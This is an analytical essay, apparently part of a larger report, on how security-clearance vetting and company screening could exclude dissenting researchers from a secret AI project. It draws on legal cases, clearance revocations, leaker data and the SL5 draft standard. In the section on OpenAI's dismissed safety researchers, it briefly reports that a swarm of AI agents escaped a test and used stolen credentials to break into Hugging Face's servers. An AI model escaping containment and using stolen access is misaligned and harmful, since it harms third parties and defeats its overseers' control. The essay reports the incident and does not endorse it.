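- associating or sympathising with people or groups that use or advocate force, or use other illegal or unconstitutional means, to overthrow or influence a government, stop officials from doing their jobs, take revenge for perceived wrongs, or deprive others of their rights

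An AI researcher who signed an open letter against a secret project, or marched lawfully outside a laboratory, would have done none of these things. A researcher who belonged to a group that illegally blocked the gates of a federal laboratory might have trouble getting a clearance. Even then, adjudicators may excuse a researcher who was involved only briefly, out of curiosity or academic interest, or who left on learning of the group's unlawful aims.

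Henderson (2019), a retired clearance investigator, reads the allegiance guideline as concerned with unlawful speech and action. He says most of what people think of as disloyalty falls under the guidelines on foreign ties. He also notes that the 2017 revision added a clause about placing another country's interests above those of the United States. That clause could affect a researcher who wants to share safety techniques with Chinese laboratories. A researcher can want this for everyone's safety without preferring China, but "any reason to suspect" someone's allegiance is enough to raise the concern, and adjudicators must resolve doubt against the applicant.

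The Security Executive Agent also forbids discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability or sexual orientation, but the list does not include political opinion. The First Amendment still protects political opinion, though an applicant would have to go to court to enforce that protection.

Adjudicators seem to use the allegiance guideline very rarely. EASI Consult (2009), a contractor that reviewed the guidelines for the intelligence agencies, reported that none of 1,084 screened applicants had a significant allegiance problem. If those applicants were a random sample, the true rate was almost certainly below about 3 in 1,000. However, an adjudicator who disliked an applicant's politics could record a different reason for denying clearance.

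### Other grounds, and no grounds

Guideline E, on personal conduct, would be the easiest to use against dissenters. It covers "disruptive" or inappropriate behaviour, repeated rule-breaking, releasing an employer's confidential information, and breaking a written promise that was a condition of employment. An AI researcher who told a journalist that a company had skipped a safety test might fall under the last two, even if they had never seen a government secret. Adjudicators may also refuse clearance because of several small concerns that would not justify a refusal individually.

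As in the Oppenheimer case, officials would find it much harder to refuse clearance to an objector with a clean record than to one with debts, relatives abroad and an old dispute with an employer.

After someone joins, a manager can sideline them for dissent without involving an adjudicator. If a safety researcher kept objecting to a test, the manager could move them out of the compartment where it takes place. The researcher would keep their clearance and salary but wouldn't have enough information to object to anything in particular. Private employers can simply dismiss staff, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers in October 2026 over disputed breaches of its information rules.

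### Challenging a decision

Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a naval base for nuclear missile submarines because the Navy refused him a clearance, citing criminal convictions and past drinking problems. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board cannot examine the merits of a clearance refusal. It can check whether the job required a clearance, whether the agency denied one and whether the agency followed the proper procedure. The Court wrote that the general presumption in favour of appeals "runs aground" on national security, in a passage quoted by Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

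Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, argued that officials read too much into the case when they cite it, as they often do, as proof that the President has unchecked power over clearances. The justices had to decide what Congress had intended the board to review, and their remarks about presidential power went beyond that question. If Fisher is right, Congress could pass a law giving applicants more protection.

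Constitutional claims are less clearly barred. Later in 1988 the Supreme Court let a CIA employee who was dismissed after disclosing that he was gay bring constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. But that case concerned a dismissal, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* described the legal position on clearances as a recurring source of confusion.

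The confusion over how Egan limits the courts has continued. In April 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a former Homeland Security employee's claim that officials had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026), the judges held that Egan limits what courts may review but does not, as the lower court had thought, take away their power to hear the case. Three weeks later a government lawyer told the appeals court in Washington that judges cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was race or religion (Foretek, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, 2026).

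Whistleblowers have a separate remedy. In 2012 President Obama barred officials from using clearance decisions to retaliate against them, and in 2014 Congress put a similar rule into law. Officials may not take away a clearance because someone lawfully reported a crime, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a specific danger to public safety to an approved recipient, such as an inspector general or an intelligence committee in Congress. The rule also covers need-to-know decisions, so it applies, at least formally, to a researcher whom a manager has moved out of a compartment.

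The researcher would first have to appeal within the agency, and could then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case. The agency wins if it shows that it would have made the same decision anyway, and reviewers must give "utmost deference" to its assessment of the threat. The panel can recommend a remedy but cannot order one, and the statute creates no right to challenge the merits of the decision in court. The protection also depends on inspectors general who feel secure in their jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the one at the Defense Department.

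A secret AI project would need people to report managers who falsify safety tests, and to speak up when they think an honest test is too easy. The law would cover a researcher who reported the falsification to an inspector general. It probably would not cover one who kept arguing in meetings that a test was too easy, because a difference of judgement is not a report of wrongdoing.

### Clearances taken from critics

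On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the clearances of about fifty former intelligence officials and his former national security adviser, John Bolton. The officials had signed a letter before the 2020 election saying that a story about Joe Biden's son looked like a Russian operation. In his order, Trump accused them of using the intelligence agencies' reputation to influence the election, and Bolton of publishing sensitive information in his memoir.

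In March 2025 Trump named fifteen more people, including Biden, Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and the former Republican congresswoman Liz Cheney. He told every agency head to revoke their clearances and cut off their access to secrets immediately, according to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). His stated reason was that their access was "no longer in the national interest".

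The following month he issued separate orders against two officials from his first administration. One was Miles Taylor, whom the White House called an "egregious leaker". Taylor (2026), in *I criticized Trump and lost my clearance*, says he was punished for writing about the President's failings. The other was Chris Krebs, who had headed the government's cybersecurity agency and publicly rejected claims that the 2020 election was rigged. Trump accused him of censoring conservatives, and also suspended clearances at the security company where he worked. An AI company with a government contract might see the risk of such a suspension as a reason not to hire a prominent critic of the President.

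On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, saying they had politicised intelligence or failed to protect it. One of them, Harry Hannah, had worked in intelligence for 41 years and learned of the decision from a friend who had seen the list online. In The Steady State and Hannah (2026), *Purged by Tweet*, published by a group of former national security officials, he writes that he had no social media accounts and had never received a specific allegation. He believes the purpose was to frighten serving staff into silence. He infers this from how the government treated him, and he is not a neutral source, but punishing people without telling them why would discourage criticism whatever Gabbard intended.

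Another person on the list was Vinh Nguyen, one of the NSA's leading experts on AI and mathematics. The New York Times reported that the agency's acting director had tried to protect him and asked Gabbard for the evidence against him. Unlike Groves with Oppenheimer, the director could not settle the matter himself. This suggests that a project's need for a scientist may not protect them when someone above the project objects.

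The most recent case involves Frank Kendall, who ran the Air Force under Biden. The Trump administration revoked his clearance on 7 August 2026, claiming that he had disclosed sensitive information about the jet that Qatar gave to Trump. Kendall denied disclosing anything classified and said he would sue, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

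Kendall hired Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had already sued over the revocation of his own clearance. Zaid was one of the fifteen people on the March list. His clients have included the intelligence officer whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment (Knight Institute, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, 2026). On 23 December 2025 Judge Amir Ali blocked the revocation (PBS, *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*). Ali found that Zaid would probably succeed in showing that the government had punished him for protected speech (Nonprofit Issues, *DC Court enjoins revocation of security clearance*).

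The ruling still allowed agencies to revoke Zaid's clearance for independent reasons through their normal procedures (Associated Press, 2025). The government said it would obey the ruling while it appealed, but left open the possibility that intelligence agencies might try again (Law360, *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*). In its appeal, the Justice Department argued that the Constitution leaves clearance decisions to the executive (Washington Examiner, *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored*, 2026).

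### The law firms and the CIA officers

Trump also suspended security clearances at the law firms Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey. His orders restricted their lawyers' entry to federal buildings and required government contractors to disclose any work with the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. He accused the firms of "weaponizing" the legal system.

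Four trial judges struck the orders down. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Judge Beryl Howell wrote that no earlier president had issued such an order. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge John Bates found that the government had chosen the firm because of its causes, its clients and a lawyer it once employed.

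The Justice Department told the appeals court in March 2026 that it would drop its appeals, then changed its mind. At the hearing in May, its lawyer argued that the Constitution does not protect a firm's decision to hire lawyers who, in the President's view, have behaved improperly. The three judges asked him why the orders sometimes relied on national security and sometimes on the vaguer "national interest", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*. The firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, said that one Perkins Coie lawyer had received a clearance in February 2025 after an exhaustive individual investigation, but lost it within weeks along with everyone else at the firm. Some of those affected were about to serve as military reserve officers, the Texas Lawbook reported. Bloomberg Government expected a decision within weeks (*DOJ Makes Little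 Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*), but none seems to have followed by early December.

The firms and Zaid had unusually strong cases because the President had announced his reasons and skipped the ordinary process. If an agency opened a routine review of one employee and recorded a concern under guideline E, a judge would have much less to examine. The courts may therefore be better at stopping a purge that is announced publicly than one carried out through routine reviews.

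The government has also removed intelligence staff without relying on their clearances. In 2025 it dismissed officers at the CIA and Gabbard's office who had worked on diversity and accessibility programmes, which Trump had ordered agencies to close. In July 2026 a divided appeals court upheld an order requiring the agencies to let them appeal internally (Law360, *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). In August the government asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*). Managers had often assigned the officers to those programmes, so the dismissals are weak evidence of the officers' own opinions, but they show that people can lose their jobs for work they did under a previous president.

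These orders named or affected a few hundred people at most, out of more than four million with clearances, and most of the individuals named had left government. The orders are good evidence that leaders can punish critics by taking away access, but weak evidence about ordinary vetting, because no adjudicator made these decisions.

### Leak hunts and questions about the President's policies

In 2025 several agencies used polygraphs to look for employees who had talked to the press. The Department of Homeland Security began testing staff early in the year and said it was unapologetic about rooting out leakers. The Defense Department threatened similar tests. The FBI said that serious leaks had prompted its own tests, but The New York Times reported in July that examiners had asked some senior staff whether they had ever said anything negative about the bureau's director, Kash Patel.

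Unlike a question about leaking, which concerns a breach of the rules, a question about criticising the director tests personal allegiance. SEAD 4 treats refusing an investigator's "lawful" question as a serious matter, so an employee who objected would risk being wrong about whether the question was lawful. Failing the polygraph would also prove little, because a strict one flags many innocent people.

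Passing a polygraph did not always protect people from dismissal either. Cameron Hamilton, the acting head of the federal disaster agency, passed one in March 2025 over a suspected leak. In May, while the administration was considering abolishing his agency, he told Congress that he did not think it should do so. Officials dismissed him the next day.

The administration also asked job applicants about its policies. In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies to ask most applicants for civil service jobs four essay questions. One asked which of the President's executive orders or policy priorities mattered to the applicant, and how they would help carry them out. The office said agencies must not use the answers as an ideological test, but unions sued in November 2025, arguing that the question was such a test. An applicant can explain how they would carry out a lawful policy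 without agreeing with it, but someone who names no policy they would be glad to advance has good reason to fear that the hiring manager will notice.

Questions for senior security posts were sometimes blunter. In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that interviewers had asked candidates for intelligence and law enforcement jobs whether the 2020 election was stolen. The administration's general defence was that people in such jobs should support the President's agenda. That is a normal requirement for political appointees, but it would be much more worrying for the engineers on a classified AI project, whose main value as a check is that they would refuse an improper order from any president.

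These questions come up before or alongside the clearance process, not as part of it, so a researcher could satisfy all thirteen guidelines and still not get the job.

### Cleared people who leaked

Vetting has plainly failed to keep out everyone who would later reject government policy, or disregard the rules:

| Person | First cleared | Began leaking | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ellsberg, defence analyst | By the early 1960s | Copied the papers from 1969, published in 1971 | Opposition to the Vietnam War |
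| Chelsea Manning, army analyst | 2008 | 2010 | Wanted a public debate about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan |
| Edward Snowden, intelligence contractor | By 2006 | 2013 | Opposition to mass surveillance |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard technician | 2021 | 2022 | Wanted to impress friends online |

Ellsberg is the clearest case of someone who changed his mind. A former Marine officer, he supported the war when he joined the Pentagon in 1964, but lost faith in it after two years in Vietnam and long study of the secret record. An investigator who asked for his honest opinion in 1964 would have had no reason to exclude him. He became a dissenter through the work itself, which no check on applicants could have detected.

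Snowden says his views also changed while he held a clearance. In 2011 he passed a reinvestigation that officials later criticised as careless. Teixeira had no policy he wanted to change, so his case belongs with those about reliability. He received access even though his school had suspended him for violent remarks. Colleagues later caught him taking notes on secret material, but his superiors did not stop him.

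These examples cannot show how often vetting stops dissenters. Almost everyone who leaks secrets from the inside must first have received access to them, so a list of leakers leaves out nearly all the dissenters whom vetting turned away.

### When insiders turn

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center has compiled the best data on when people begin to betray secrets. Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans involved in espionage or related offences.

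| Age when espionage began | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 38% | 56% | 16% |
| 40 or over | 24% | 24% | 51% |

The recent offenders were much older, which suggests that many had worked for years before they offended. Sixty per cent of them volunteered rather than being recruited. But age is only a rough proxy for time since clearance, some recent offenders had never held a clearance, and the study covers only people who were discovered.

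Most of the spies were also not dissenters in the sense that matters for an AI project. Among those who began after 1990, the most common motive was money, at 28 per cent, followed by divided loyalties at 22 per cent. Disgruntlement came close behind, but that usually means anger at an employer rather than a principled objection to a policy. Herbig profiles only eight leakers, including Manning and Snowden, which is too few for reliable percentages. According to an essay in the CIA's journal, its author left leaking out of a 2003 article because it was not then a leading threat. Research on insiders therefore developed mainly from the study of spies.

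EASI Consult looked for evidence that allegiance problems predict later betrayal and found no study that had tested this. The best clue was that 46 per cent of the 37 spies caught from 1990 to 2007 had shown allegiance to another country or cause, compared with none of the screened applicants. But nobody had recorded whether the spies' loyalties were visible when they applied or emerged later, or checked how many loyal employees would show similar signs.

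### Declared and undeclared dissent

Vetting probably catches people who have announced their objections more easily than those who keep quiet or change their minds later. The share of eventual objectors it removes is the share whose views are visible when they apply, multiplied by the proportion of those people it rejects. If one in five eventual objectors has visible views and vetting rejects half of them, it removes 10 per cent of eventual objectors. Rejecting everyone with visible views would still let in the other 80 per cent.

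For someone like Ellsberg, v was close to zero. It could be much higher in AI, because many researchers have signed open letters or written blog posts about the technology's risks, or worked for groups that campaign on them. Since 2016, investigators have been allowed to examine applicants' public social media posts for information relevant to the guidelines. They are not supposed to hold lawful opinions against anyone, but they could easily find such opinions.

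Losing the declared objectors might also do more harm than losing the same number of other staff, because people who have thought about a danger for years are more likely to recognise it and less likely to wait for someone else to speak first. But people with no record of concern about AI safety may object too, and managers will have had no reason to watch them.

Continuous vetting does little to find these later objectors, since its routine checks do not cover opinions. A manager would notice them only when they spoke up. Removing them would then be up to the manager, and whistleblower protections would matter more than anything in SEAD 4.

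### Comparing the cleared with the refused

No published study compares the opinions of people who pass vetting with those of people who fail or withdraw. Agencies record why they refuse an applicant, but not whether the applicant was likely to challenge a superior, so v and r are guesses.

Agencies could estimate r quite cheaply with an experiment on adjudicators. Researchers would write two versions of each fictional case file, identical except that in one the applicant had taken part in lawful protests against a government AI programme. They would then assign the versions to adjudicators at random, without telling them what was being tested. If adjudicators normally approved 90 per cent of the files, researchers would need about 700 decisions on each version to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 85 per cent.

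The experiment would not show whether managers removed objectors afterwards. To find that out, an outside body would have to survey applicants before the vetting decision, asking whether they had ever refused an instruction or reported a superior, and what they would do if a project broke the law. It would then follow everyone for several years, including those who withdrew, and record who gained access, who lost it and why. Former staff would need to be able to report losing access to a compartment without revealing what was in it. The study would also have to keep individual answers from the agencies, because objectors would otherwise have a strong reason to lie.

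## How AI companies vet staff with access to models

Most of the people who would staff a secret frontier AI project now work for private companies, which decide for themselves whom to trust with their models. In 2024, according to Aschenbrenner, these companies did almost no background checks. They have since hired counterintelligence staff, and some of their senior security people have helped design a far stricter system. The companies publish little about the checks they actually carry out.

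### The five Sensitivity Levels

The most detailed public design is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026. It describes how a company could reach Security Level 5, which means it could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable hostile states. The attacker it considers has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft, wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to do so. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the best current practice at frontier companies falls short of Security Level 5, and the companies will probably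 reach the point of automating AI research before they reach that level.

Under the draft, a company assigns every job one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenLs). SenL-1 covers jobs with access to ordinary company systems, and SenL-5 covers jobs with custody of model weights. SenL-2 to SenL-4 cover jobs with increasing access to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. The draft leaves the exact boundaries to a separate framework document.

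| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits; rescreening every 18 months | Nondisclosure agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | As SenL-1, with rescreening at least as often | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and with referees | Also give notice of travel and accept two-person approval of important operations |
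| SenL-5 | Interviews, and intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems; rescreening every 13 months | Also follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The draft's disclosure form, called a "Private SF-86", is modeled on the government's questionnaire. Everyone fills it in, even at SenL-1, and the company checks the answers against sources a private employer may lawfully use. New staff can start work before the vetting ends if the company adds safeguards, an arrangement much like an interim clearance.

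The screening rules have no citizenship requirement. A Canadian researcher who could not get an American clearance could in principle hold SenL-5, although Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. The duty to report foreign contacts would still fall mostly on people from abroad. A researcher whose parents, siblings and old classmates all live in another country could have to file reports constantly, depending on which contacts count.

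### What a company cannot find out

Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private version of the government's clearance system. But they write that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that companies facing state adversaries may need classified contracts, an arrangement for sharing information with the government, or a new law. The first open question in the draft is whether companies need any of these.

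A company can ask an applicant about meetings with foreign officials and phone the applicant's references, but it cannot search intelligence files for the applicant's name. Rescreening staff more often does not make up for this, because the same checks, repeated every 13 months, will keep missing the same things.

The draft partly compensates by limiting what one untrustworthy employee could do. Two people must approve important operations on the most capable models, and at least one of them must hold SenL-5 if the operation involves the weights. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a thief with full access would still struggle to copy them. These measures work even if vetting fails, without excluding any candidates. A company that invested heavily in them could reasonably accept more risk in hiring.

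Security specialists seem to have similar priorities. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked the field's needs. The paper recommends that companies and government cooperate in several areas, including vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. However, participants did not rate vetting among the ten most important needs, which include protecting models with secure hardware.

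### Technology control plans

Export law gives companies another reason to give employees different levels of access. A technology control plan is a written procedure for deciding which employees may see controlled technology, and on what conditions. Khawam and Schnabel explain in Just Security that defence contractors, chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have used such plans for decades to employ foreigners without breaking the rules on deemed exports. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

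An AI company would need to record more than who opened which file, which is usually enough elsewhere. An internal AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file, for instance when a tester asks it about weapons, so Khawam and Schnabel would have companies log employees' prompts and the models' outputs. These logs would deter misuse and help investigators after a leak. They would also give managers a detailed record of what their researchers were working on and worrying about.

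Khawam and Schnabel point to a screening provision in the rules on military technology. Under it, employers look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, or business ties. Nationality alone does not bar someone. Khawam and Schnabel would apply this review to a middle group, the people who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities in weapons or hacking.

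This test is better than nationality for a Canadian with no worrying ties, but perhaps not for a researcher from China who calls home every week. The employer would look for contact with foreign nationals, among other things, and nearly everyone who grew up abroad has some.

### California's law and the offer of federal help

Many frontier companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies to background reports that employers buy from outside firms. The employer must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. In testimony quoted by Just Security, he argued that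 a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

He has a point that real spies would learn what the investigators knew. But most people with a worrying report will not be spies, and some reports will be wrong. Someone mistaken for another person of the same name can correct the error only by seeing the report. Federal applicants can appeal a denial, but people turned down by private employers have few comparable protections. California's right to a copy of the report is one of them. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt how much employee monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois law.

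The federal government has offered to help AI companies vet their staff. In June 2026, a week before the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 required the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. According to Just Security, the memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form this help may take. Companies can therefore decline the help, and agencies are not obliged to vet anyone. In July, Khawam and Schnabel were still waiting to see what the offer would lead to.

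One proposal is for agencies to keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would fill the largest gap in private vetting and avoid some of the conflict with California's law. Another proposal is for Congress to override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

The arrangement could be worse for an employee than either system alone. An intelligence agency might advise against someone without telling the company why, and the company would probably follow the advice. The employee might have no right to reasons or an appeal, because nobody had formally denied a clearance. Congress or the agencies could fix this by attaching the ordinary review rights to any adverse recommendation, though this would make vetting somewhat slower.

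### The recording device at OpenAI

The October 2026 arrest at OpenAI has become the main example of why companies might want such help. Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined the company in July 2025, is accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. According to the Department of Justice, OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, about two days after someone installed it. It was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted.

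According to ABC News, prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They say Alfozan replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

The case has weakened since the arrest, at least as an example of espionage. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to a single count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and his trial will begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). On 24 November a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The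 Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

Alfozan's lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. The prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

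If the allegations are true, the five-level system might not have caught Alfozan. Forms and reporting duties depend on honest answers, and an employer cannot normally read its staff's private WhatsApp messages. The system also grades people by the access their job gives them. Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings in that room, so a company might have placed him at a fairly low level. Locked doors and regular searches for hidden devices would have been more useful than another interview. OpenAI's staff found the recorder themselves.

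### Counterintelligence staff

AI companies have been hiring people to look for spies. Reuters compiled figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, which Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reported in Fortune in mid-November:

| Company | Hired for counterintelligence, 2025 | Hired in 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 22 |
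| Nvidia | not given | 16 |

Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. The companies have also recruited former intelligence leaders. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024, and Anthropic appointed a former deputy director of the CIA to an advisory council in 2025.

The growth is rapid, but the numbers are small and do not measure how closely anyone vets staff. Counterintelligence in a company includes tracking outside hackers and protecting executives, and the current vacancies Ma lists include an engineer to study threats. Both companies seem to have taken insider espionage more seriously in 2026 than in 2024, when Anthropic hired nine such people.

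A company's security investigators work for the people they might have to investigate, whereas an adjudicator at a government agency does not report to the applicant. A security employee who is worried about the company's chief executive therefore has few people to tell.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, the day agents arrested Alfozan, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), published by the Associated Press, covers both sides. The dispute was about the company's own rules on information, and nobody reported that a security clearance was involved.

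OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say which information they had mishandled, or how.

The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their account of the dismissals in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on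 commitments to keep advanced AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also said they feared that the way people had talked about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made staff less willing to disagree openly.

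Outsiders cannot tell which account is right from what either side has published, and both could be partly right. A researcher can break a real rule while doing something useful for safety, and a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against people who have annoyed it. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material in a similar way. The company's account would be much more convincing if it dismissed them too, or if nobody else did anything comparable, while the researchers' account would be much more convincing if colleagues who had raised no safety concerns received only a warning.

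Safety researchers are unusually exposed to such disputes, because part of their job is to tell outsiders about problems the company would often prefer to keep quiet. Under stricter information rules, they need permission for more of that work.

A disputed dismissal of this kind would have more serious consequences under a clearance regime, because it could count against someone under guideline K and keep them out of every classified project. The adjudicator would have to judge a dispute between a large company and a former employee, and any doubt would count against the employee.

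The SL5 draft carries a similar risk. It reprints guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes and can help officials decide whom to monitor. A researcher who has spent six months objecting to a safety test may fit that description. In the same guidance, the institute recommends involving lawyers and warns about privacy, but Thiergart and colleagues add no safeguard there for people who dissent in good faith. A simple safeguard would be to forbid managers from treating a safety complaint as a sign of disgruntlement, and to require someone outside the complainant's chain of command to approve any extra monitoring.

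### Clearances for cryptographers

In early December 2026, Reuters reported the first serious sign that the government might require clearances for research inside AI companies. The NSA was considering requiring people in the industry to hold a clearance for sensitive work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. The report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two anonymous sources, who said the agency might also demand to see any significant finding first.

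AI companies' progress had alarmed the NSA. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were advancing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

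The sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused this research at the agency's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees it.

Reuters could not establish whether the rule would be a formal requirement, who would enforce it or how widely it would apply. The legal basis is also unclear, because a company's own mathematics is normally outside the classification system. The agency could get round this by making the companies contractors, which would also let it sponsor their staff for clearances.

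A clearance rule would affect foreign staff most. One source said that officials might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who could then no longer read it. Companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict the research to Americans. Those foreign researchers could no longer be judged individually by their contacts and conduct, the remedy Khawam and Schnabel prefer.

Americans would have to wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. One of the sources noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. The average wait is about 2.7 times that 90-day lead. If American companies stopped until their cryptographers had clearances, and Chinese companies carried on, the lead could disappear well before most of the cryptographers were back at work. The comparison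 is rough, because the 90 days describe AI models in general and some staff may already hold clearances or get interim ones. But it shows why a rule that makes sense for a long-lasting secret may not suit one that a rival could rediscover within a year.

The security researcher Christopher Soghoian made that objection to the whole plan. He told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." His argument is strong against keeping a mathematical idea secret forever, but weaker against a delay of some months, which might give banks and browser makers time to replace vulnerable encryption before anyone publishes an attack.

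### How many jobs would be sensitive

Graded access appeals to people on several sides because only a few employees would be strictly vetted, and everyone else would have ordinary employment. Khawam and Schnabel expect that most employees will never need controlled information. That seems right if a company mainly wants to protect its weights, because weights are files in known places and few people need to move them.

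Ideas are harder to confine to a small group. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research that would help a rival build a comparable model, and almost everyone who does frontier research knows some of it. Even if only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, as Aschenbrenner thought, a company makes many breakthroughs, and the people who need the details are not always the same.

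Under the draft's rules on buildings, systems with direct access to the weights sit in isolated enclaves, while researchers run most experiments on a wider internal network. Even that network must be entirely inside "Red Zones", which are windowless, shielded rooms. SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone unescorted, but two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including people at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 holder to escort them continuously.

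If one escort could look after four people, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers on the protected network would need 200 SenL-5 holders who did little except escort the other 800. Vetting nearly everyone to the top level would be easier, and the five levels would in practice become two. Thiergart and colleagues may not intend this, since they describe SenL-5 as a level for custodians of weights. They have asked companies for corrections.

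If the government required clearances only for sensitive jobs, the company would need enough people who could get clearances to fill them. In the earlier example of 1,000 researchers, 720 could get a clearance under the low assumptions and 380 under the high ones. A company that could move people freely between jobs could keep all 1,000 employed as long as no more than 72 per cent of the jobs were sensitive in the first case, or 38 per cent in the second. If the share were higher, some sensitive jobs would go unfilled and some researchers without clearances would have no work.

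| Share of jobs that need a clearance | Sensitive jobs left empty, low assumptions | Sensitive jobs left empty, high assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 120 |
| 90% | 180 | 520 |

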